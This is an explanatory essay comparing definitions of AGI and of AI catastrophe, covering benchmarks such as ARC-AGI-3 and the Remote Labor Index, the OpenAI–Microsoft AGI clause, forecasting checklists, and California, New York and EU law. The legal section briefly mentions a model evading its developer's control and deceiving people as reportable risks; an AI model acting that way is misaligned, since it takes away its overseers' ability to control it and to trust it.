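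This objection affects the scores below 100 but not the definition of AGI itself, because a system reaches 100 only by getting full marks for everything, whatever the weights are. Requiring full marks causes a different problem. Keeping a musical beat is worth 1 point, so a machine that could do all the intellectual work in the world but couldn't keep a beat would score 99 and not be AGI. "AGI has arrived" therefore has very high content under this definition, but some of that content has little to do with why people care about AGI.

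Tests designed for people may measure something different in machines. Legg and Hutter, like Wang, warned that a machine could do well on IQ tests and be almost useless at anything else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that scores well on a human exam may not be able to do what a person with the same score could.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this risk by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that strength in one can't hide weakness in another. But this doesn't show that their ten abilities are a natural way to divide up what a machine can do. GPT-5's profile gives some reason for doubt, because it got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination one would hardly expect in a well-educated adult. We learn less from a machine's total score if its abilities aren't correlated as they are in people. Hendrycks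 and colleagues also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so anyone inferring job losses from it needs further evidence.

Seven months earlier, Hendrycks co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which calls the term AGI "not very useful" for policy. It recommends watching for specific dangerous abilities, such as expert virology, because a system could threaten national security even if it couldn't fold clothes. The two positions are compatible if they serve different purposes. A score out of 100 can show how far machines are from human versatility, but a government that waited for a score of 100 could react far too late.

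### Learning new skills efficiently

A system may have a skill because it learns well, or because its developers gave it millions of examples. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition.

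ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, uses this to define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. The tests use abstract puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, and have become harder as AI systems have improved. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 15,154 entries to a competition on the second version of the tests scored 24%.

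The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) considers several resources that a learner might use efficiently, including time, data and computing power, but measures only the number of actions a player takes, which allows a direct comparison with people. This measure leaves out part of Chollet's idea, because a model's score doesn't depend on how much data it was trained on. Joscha Bach objects that today's models need to read the whole internet first, so for him training is the experience that matters most.

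The definition meets the similarity criterion well for people who learn quickly and less well for experts. An old judge who learns new software slowly may still have excellent judgement, and most people would call her intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, praises Chollet's definition as workable but doubts that learning efficiently is all people mean by intelligence. It is also much harder to test whether a system meets the definition of AGI than to test it on the games. "Any skill a human can" learn covers so much that no practical test could show a system meets the definition, though failing to learn one human skill would show that it doesn't.

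Chollet's approach has been fruitful in one respect, because it led to a prediction that could turn out false. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best models now tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

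### An artificial scientist

Bennett thinks Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's both wrongly treat intelligence as a property of software. What a program achieves also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, which includes the people who decide whether it has succeeded. The same program may succeed with one robot arm and fail with another. Bennett therefore rates the software, hardware and environment together. System A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can and some others.

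Bennett then defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it has found. This gives a clearer picture of AGI than a percentage does, and it is closely connected to one reason people care about AGI, the hope of faster scientific progress. But it sets a higher standard than ordinary use does, because we would say that most people have general intelligence even though they aren't scientists.

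The underlying theory has produced at least one result. In experiments on binary arithmetic, programs that chose the least restrictive rule consistent with the examples generalised 110 to 500% better than programs that chose the simplest rule. But the theory can't rank most pairs of systems. If a chemist can do one task that a machine can't, and the machine can do a thousand that the chemist can't, neither is more adaptable under the theory's definition. Carnap had the same difficulty comparing his physicist and historian. Anyone who announces an artificial scientist also has to say which scientist they are comparing it with, and whether it has to match everything that scientist can do.

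### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors on the 2025 definition, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards. It concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody had yet tested Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions.

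Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on a test of computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages can't be converted directly into a level on the DeepMind scale, because they don't show how many skilled adults would have done worse. They don't give a score on Hendrycks's ten abilities either. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. One such failure could rule out AGI under Hendrycks's definition or ARC Prize's, but not under DeepMind's, which requires competence only on most tasks.

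It also matters which system a claim is about. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society warned against crediting one system with abilities spread across several.

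### One model, two scores

ARC Prize faced a similar dispute about a single model, Astra. It reported two scores for Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes a game to the model and determines what the model remembers between moves.

The dispute had begun in July, when OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

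ARC Prize tested Astra in both arrangements. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter lets Astra use OpenAI's own features for keeping its reasoning and summarising long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this was 34 points above Astra's best score in the standard harness, 62.7%. It also noted that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

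The 62.7% score, like the 99.9% score, measures the model together with its tools, because the standard harness is also a tool and its design affects what the model can do. The people who set the human baseline had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. In this respect the adapter seems closer than the standard harness to the conditions under which people played.

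Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge the drawback that a model then seems to become more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Bennett would presumably see this as further evidence that software has no intelligence of its own to measure. The adapter result is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do, while a researcher comparing models from different companies has good reason to use the standard one.

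The software may matter even more than Astra's results suggest. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's harness raised Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company was promoting its own product, but if the result holds up on the private games, a near-perfect score doesn't require a model as strong as Astra.

The scores don't compare Astra with the average person, either. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among only those who completed it. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Even Astra's lower score may be better than that, although Astra's score came from different games.

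ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It also believes an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra did not fully do.

ARC Prize has replaced its tests twice, but its definition of AGI doesn't depend on any one of them. Critics might call the replacements moving the goalposts, though Legg and Hutter's comparison with randomness shows why it can be reasonable to replace a test and keep the definition. Still, if no test can show that a machine meets a definition, people can keep denying that AGI has arrived whatever machines learn to do. ARC Prize could reduce this risk by stating in advance what evidence would persuade it that AGI has arrived.

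### The definitions compared

The ratings below are judgements of how well each definition helps an outsider understand what a company commits itself to when it announces AGI. A researcher who wanted to prove theorems would rate Legg and Hutter's formula much higher. For each definition, the last column gives a bridge inference that fails.

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | Inference that breaks |
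|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: expected reward across all computable environments | unclear, as people might score low | high once someone fixes the reference machine | high in theory, low in practice | high | "It scores higher, so it will be more useful to people." |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent or better on most cognitive tasks | high | medium, as the tasks and "most" remain open | good for comparing claims, little tested for prediction | high | "It is AGI, so it can do my job." |
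| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten human abilities | medium, as one small gap rules a system out | fairly high | some use by other researchers | low | "It is not AGI yet, so most jobs are safe." |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | medium | high for the games, low for "any skill" | high as a guide to research | high | "It learned the games, so it can learn my job." |
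| Bennett: adapts as generally as a human scientist | medium, as the standard is above most people | high for the theory, low for "a human scientist" | some experimental support | medium | "It is not AGI, so it cannot replace many workers." |
| Agüera y Arcas: general ability at any level of performance | low for people who expect human-level work | low | low, as it separates few current systems | high | "AGI is here, so machines can work as well as people." |

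## How good are definitions of AGI based on work, money or a checklist?

People who ask whether AGI has arrived often want to know what will happen to their jobs or their investments. Definitions based on ability help them only indirectly, since a machine with every human mental ability could still cost too much to employ. Other definitions refer directly to paid work, profits, or a fixed list of achievements.

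### Outperforming people at work

The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is simple, and anything that met it would clearly be very capable. It also seems to lead straight to the conclusion that AGI would change most people's working lives. But it leaves several questions open:

- *Which work counts?* The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, and it doesn't explain how to measure "most".
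- *How good does the work have to be?* A system could outperform the average worker, the average professional in each field, or the best one.
- *How much supervision may the system need?* "Highly autonomous" could describe a system that finishes a week-long project alone, or only one that also decides which projects are worth doing.
- *Does anyone have to use it?* A system might outperform people at work that the law reserves for people, or do the work better but at ten times the cost.

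Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work can depend on how we measure work. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 do physical jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 work at computers for $90,000. A system that outperforms everyone at computer work but has no body would outperform people at two-thirds of the work if we measure it by pay, but only 40% if we count workers.

The standard of quality matters just as much. The research organisation Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. A few weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including newer versions of both,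 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Depending on the standard used, one could conclude that these models can do about two-thirds of what Epoch asked for or that they can't yet do the job.

OpenAI has also used a definition that doesn't mention work. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, which give AGI less prominence than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

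### Measuring part of the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance computer work AI systems can do to a professional standard. It uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. One client wanted five animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another wanted furniture plans for an apartment. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

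An AI system receives the brief and the client's files and must deliver finished work without asking questions. Three people then compare its work with the professional's. The system passes if most of them judge that its work fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. They forgive minor flaws if the professional's version has similar ones, but a half-finished animation gets no credit.

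In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman had described as AGI.

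Some of this rise came from better conditions. The first agents generally had an hour per project and little suitable software, whereas those tested in July had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score was still only 4% in February, after the developers had extended the time limit and added software. Better models therefore probably account for much of the later progress.

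A score of 41.3% measures performance on a selection of projects, not the share of all remote work that AI can do. The projects come from 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team or conversations with the client, most legal work, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These omissions may make AI systems look better than they are. But the researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do much of it, which lowers the score. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

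The choice of projects can greatly affect the result. Brand and Burnham compared the index with GDPval, a set of mostly research and writing tasks that OpenAI developed from 44 occupations. In February 2026, when the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, evaluators preferred the best system's work to a professional's on 60% of GDPval tasks and rated the two equal on another 14%. OpenAI could have cited GDPval as evidence that its system already met the Charter definition, and a critic could have used the Remote Labor Index to argue that it was far from doing so.

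Counting projects and counting money also give different results. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The index has no obvious score at which machines "outperform humans". A second freelancer would not always match the first one's work, so a system as good as a typical freelancer might score well below 100%.

Human judges seem essential for now. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, and a malformed 3D model that looked nothing like it. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. An employer who can't check the work carefully may also accept bad work.

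Even a near-perfect score would not show that machines could replace whole jobs, because each project comes with complete instructions and is separate from the rest of a business. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that AI systems with very high scores would mostly change how people work, so that they spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

Work also changes when machines take over part of it. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of people who did calculations for a living. Electronic calculators automated that job but could not do the new jobs these people moved to. If "economically valuable work" means today's work, a system could meet the Charter definition and later fall behind as people found new kinds of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues think this is less likely with AI, because a system that could do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to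 learn new jobs too. That is plausible, but a score on a fixed set of projects can't establish that a system is able to learn new jobs.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, accepts a narrower definition, under which an AI is AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI by this standard. Because the definition leaves out those other tasks, meeting it is weaker evidence that people will lose their jobs.

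### Transformative AI

Someone who cares mainly about the effects of AI can define a concept by those effects, without referring to intelligence. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A hundred narrow programs that designed drugs, drove lorries and ran factories might together be transformative, even if none of them could hold a conversation. A machine that could do any intellectual work would not be transformative if its owners never used it outside the laboratory.

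This concept suits a foundation that is deciding what to prepare for, because it picks out the outcome the foundation cares about. Having its own name also makes people less likely to confuse it with AGI. But it is not very exact, since there is no agreed way to compare a new technology with the industrial revolution while the change is still happening.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, proposed a more exact definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that grows by 30% doubles in less than three. Because the definition covers software that isn't yet widely used, people can identify transformative AI before growth accelerates, and waiting until then would be too late for most preparations. But to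 identify it early, they have to estimate what would happen if everyone used it.

Without further assumptions, a forecast of transformative AI by 2040 doesn't imply a forecast of AGI by 2040, or vice versa. Only the AGI forecast would be true if general machines existed by then but hardly anyone used them, and only the forecast of transformative AI would be true if narrow systems had transformed the economy by themselves.

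### A hundred billion dollars

OpenAI and Microsoft had a more immediate reason to want a definition. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, so a lot of money could depend on whether something was AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

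This definition has almost nothing in common with the ordinary concept of AGI. A system that was brilliant at selling advertisements and useless at everything else might qualify, while a machine that could do all the world's intellectual work might not, if competitors had similar machines and drove the price down to cost. If OpenAI achieved AGI in this sense, we would know that its systems can make enough money, but very little about what else they can do.

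The definition makes sense for the contract, however. An investor wants to keep its rights until its investment has paid off, and accountants can count profits, whereas a court would struggle to decide whether a machine was intelligent. The companies could have called the threshold "full return" instead of "AGI" without changing the terms.

The reported wording gives an exact figure but is still ambiguous, because it refers to the *ability* to generate profits. Suppose an OpenAI system makes a profit of $10 billion a year for ten years. If the ability is enough, and the system had it from the start, OpenAI achieved AGI at launch, although nobody could have been sure then. If the profits have to come in first, the same system became AGI ten years later without any change to its software.

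In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). If the panel agreed, this would end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 either way.

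The announcement didn't give the panel's criteria, so outsiders had no good way to predict its verdict. A panel can settle a dispute without making the concept clearer to outsiders. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, which OpenAI had a financial reason to make, but it would have had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration.

The clause now appears to have no effect. In February 2026 the companies said that their definition and procedure were unchanged, but they amended the agreement again on 27 April. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that AGI no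 longer affects the payments. Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but what OpenAI owed Microsoft apparently didn't depend on whether he was right.

### Two checklists for forecasters

Forecasters need questions that somebody can eventually answer with a date. The forecasting site Metaculus has two such questions about AGI. In each, forecasters predict when developers will announce a single system that meets four criteria.

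| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges do their best to unmask the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which mostly test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many fields |
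| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, with one attempt at each |
| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |

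Both questions also require the system to be unified. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question and also report its progress in the game or on the model car. The weaker question uses tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily, and the stronger one uses tasks that at least some people can do.

The forecast date for the weaker question has moved later, even though AI systems have become far more capable. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a forecast of 18 October 2025 when a user of the prediction market site Manifold opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. In December 2024 the median was 14 October 2026, and by August 2025 it was 19 April 2027. In July 2026 the question was still open, with a median of September 2027, almost two years later than the first of these forecasts.

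One reason is that the criteria have aged. The last Loebner Prize contest took place in 2019 and nobody ever won the silver prize, so somebody has to decide what "of the type" means now. Companies also have little reason to build a chatbot that pretends to be human. The limit on SAT exams made sense when a model that had seen many of them might have memorised the answers, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten. Anthropic's latest models took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check, yet they might still fail a criterion about school mathematics because of their training data.

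*Montezuma's Revenge* causes another problem because someone has to train or test a system on the game under the right conditions and announce the result, and developers have little commercial reason to do so. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI in 2025 because of this game and the requirement for a unified system.

A list of criteria that a system must meet all at once is at most as likely to be met as its least likely item. Suppose each of the other three criteria is shown to be met by 2028 in nine of ten equally weighted histories, but the Atari criterion in only four. The checklist is then met in at most four histories, so predicting that it will be met has a content of at least 0.6, and much of that content is about whether anyone tests a system on an old video game.

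The stronger question avoids some of these problems but is no closer to ordinary usage. A system with no robotic skill fails it, even if it can do every office job. The question may also be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model could pass without being able to develop truly new abilities. Traders in that very small market put the chance that the Metaculus question is too weak at 76%. In Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, traders put the expected date in 2036.

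Both checklists are still useful for tracking forecasts, because their wording stays the same while opinions change. But a forecast of September 2027 is a forecast of when someone will announce a system that meets four particular criteria, and anyone who quotes it as a date for AGI should include those criteria.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a scientist sceptical of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose a more flexible checklist for a bet. It draws on two essays in which Marcus proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. The ten tasks are, in short:

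1. Understand a new film, including its characters and plot twists, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
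7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize with little or no human help.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At these odds, the bet favours Brundage's side financially only if the probability of eight or more is above 10/11, about 91%.

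Allowing two failures makes this test more robust than the Metaculus checklists, because one badly chosen task can't decide the result. But AI must still succeed at eight of the ten tasks, including at least one of the three that require prize-winning work, which very few people could do. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage objected that these three tasks come close to superintelligence and require more than AGI should. Passing would be strong evidence of exceptional ability, but an AI that succeeded at only seven tasks could still match an educated adult in every respect.

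The tasks are also less exact than an exam score. Judges may disagree about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, and the bet seems to allow different systems to do different tasks, whereas Metaculus requires a single system. But the test should age better, because people will still understand "worthy of a Nobel Prize" after the SAT exams of 2016 have been forgotten.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that forecast is nearly two years old. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is good evidence of progress on the tenth task, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are good evidence of progress on the fourth.

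### How these definitions compare

As before, the ratings are for an outsider trying to understand an announcement of AGI. The profit threshold would rate much higher for settling a contract. The Remote Labor Index and transformative AI were not proposed as definitions of AGI, but are included for comparison.

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | Inference that breaks |
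|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | fairly high | low, as the work, quality, supervision and use remain open | medium, as it directs attention to measurable work | high | "It outperforms people, so employers will replace them." |
| Remote Labor Index, with an agreed pass mark | medium, as it covers only some computer work | fairly high, but it needs human judges | high for tracking progress, little tested for predicting job losses | medium | "It passed half the projects, so half of remote jobs will go." |
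| Transformative AI: an effect as great as the industrial revolution | low, by design | low, or medium with a growth rate | high for long-term planning | high | "It transformed the economy, so it can think like a person." |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, as reported: able to generate about $100 billion in profits | very low | fairly high, apart from "able to" | low outside the contract | high | "OpenAI has AGI, so its systems can do most intellectual work." |
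| OpenAI and Microsoft: a declaration that an expert panel verifies | unclear without the panel's criteria | low for outsiders, though the verdict is definite | low | high | "The panel said no, so the system is not dangerous." |
| Metaculus, weaker question | low, as old tests can exclude very capable systems | fairly high, but declining with age | medium, as forecasts stay comparable | low | "Nobody has met the criteria, so AI is still behind a college student." |
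| Metaculus, stronger question | medium, as it requires robotic skill | fairly high | medium, for the same reason | low | "It met the criteria, so it can learn any job." |
| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten tasks | medium, as it demands some prize-winning work | medium, as judges need taste | some, as it led to a bet that one side will lose | low | "It managed only seven, so it is less capable than most people." |

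## When does harm count as a catastrophe?

Under California law, an AI model that might seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident can pose a "catastrophic risk". For its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of everyone alive, which today would be more than 800 million people. Philosophers who write about existential catastrophe define it by how much of humanity's future is lost rather than by the number of deaths.

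### California's law, clause by clause

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which it calls frontier developers. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" rather than "catastrophe". A risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- *It is foreseeable and material.* The law gives no probability for either word. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths would presumably be material and a one-in-a-billion chance of 51 injuries would not, but developers have to judge the cases in between.
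- *The developer's activities would contribute materially to the harm.* They need not be the only cause, or even the main one.
- *The harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property.* So 51 serious injuries are enough, but 50 deaths are not. Property includes intangible things, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. A stock market crash therefore wouldn't qualify just because it wiped a trillion dollars off share prices.
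- *The harm arises from a single incident.* The law doesn't explain where one incident ends and another begins.
- *In that incident, the model does one of three things.* It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.
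- *No exclusion applies.* The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially.

The list of conduct matters as much as the numbers. California's definition and the insurer's have similar thresholds but cover almost opposite cases. Suppose a model that sets drug doses makes an error and kills 5,000 patients. California's law would not count this as a catastrophe, because the model has not helped with a weapon, committed murder or escaped anyone's control. The insurer's definition would count it, because its threshold is 100 deaths from a fault in an AI system. If a terrorist started a pandemic with a model's help, California's definition would cover it and the insurer's would not.

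The legal duties that depend on the definition explain some of these choices. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. These are a separate category that includes any loss of control of a model that causes injury, and some kinds of deception by a model even when nobody is hurt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

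Because these duties mainly require disclosure, a low threshold is reasonable. If a company describes a risk that turns out to be small, it has only done some unnecessary paperwork. The same threshold would be much harder to defend in a law that banned models, just as the possibility of a deadly crash doesn't justify banning air travel.

### From 100 people to 50

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes the bill two months before it passed. That version required more than 100 people to die or suffer serious injury, but the harm could come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, according to a second analysis by the committee, also called *SB 53* (2025), the number had dropped to 50 and only "single incident" remained.

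One of these changes widened the definition and the other narrowed it. An attack that kills 70 people at once meets only the September version, while a campaign of ten attacks that kill 40 people each meets only the July version. Which version makes a warning a stronger claim therefore depends on how likely each kind of attack is.

The list of conduct changed too. In July it covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so a cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model at every step no longer counts, unless the model also does something else on the list.

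New York's original RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), used a different term, "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The definition didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so deaths from several attacks could apparently be counted together. It also covered crimes of recklessness and gross negligence that a model might commit without meaningful human intervention. This definition had greater legal consequences than California's because the act prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

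Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the whole text, including the ban, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026).

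According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, enforcement will start in January 2027. A shared definition makes it easier for companies to comply and for New York and California to compare what they learn, but both states now leave out the same cases.

Even lawyers sometimes shorten these definitions in ways that change their meaning. A table by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares "100+ deaths" in New York with "50+ deaths" in California, but both laws also counted serious injuries. An explosion that killed nobody but seriously injured 200 people could have met either threshold.

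### The EU and OpenAI

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and gives no number of deaths. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, such a risk

- is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models,
- has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and
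- can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes businesses that build on the models.

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives negative effects on democratic processes as an example of a systemic risk. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They must also look for other risks, drawing on examples that include concentration of power. The code describes high speed and irreversibility as typical of systemic risks, but a risk can count as systemic without either.

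The EU's definition can therefore cover slow political harm that California's can't. But it is less exact, so two honest companies could easily disagree about which impacts are "significant". A company that wanted to ignore a risk could also do so more easily than under a numerical threshold.

For reporting, the EU uses a separate, more exact concept, the "serious incident", and a single death qualifies as one. The code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, so they rank incidents by urgency, which a single threshold can't do. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

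OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose this high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave very similar figures as examples of catastrophe.

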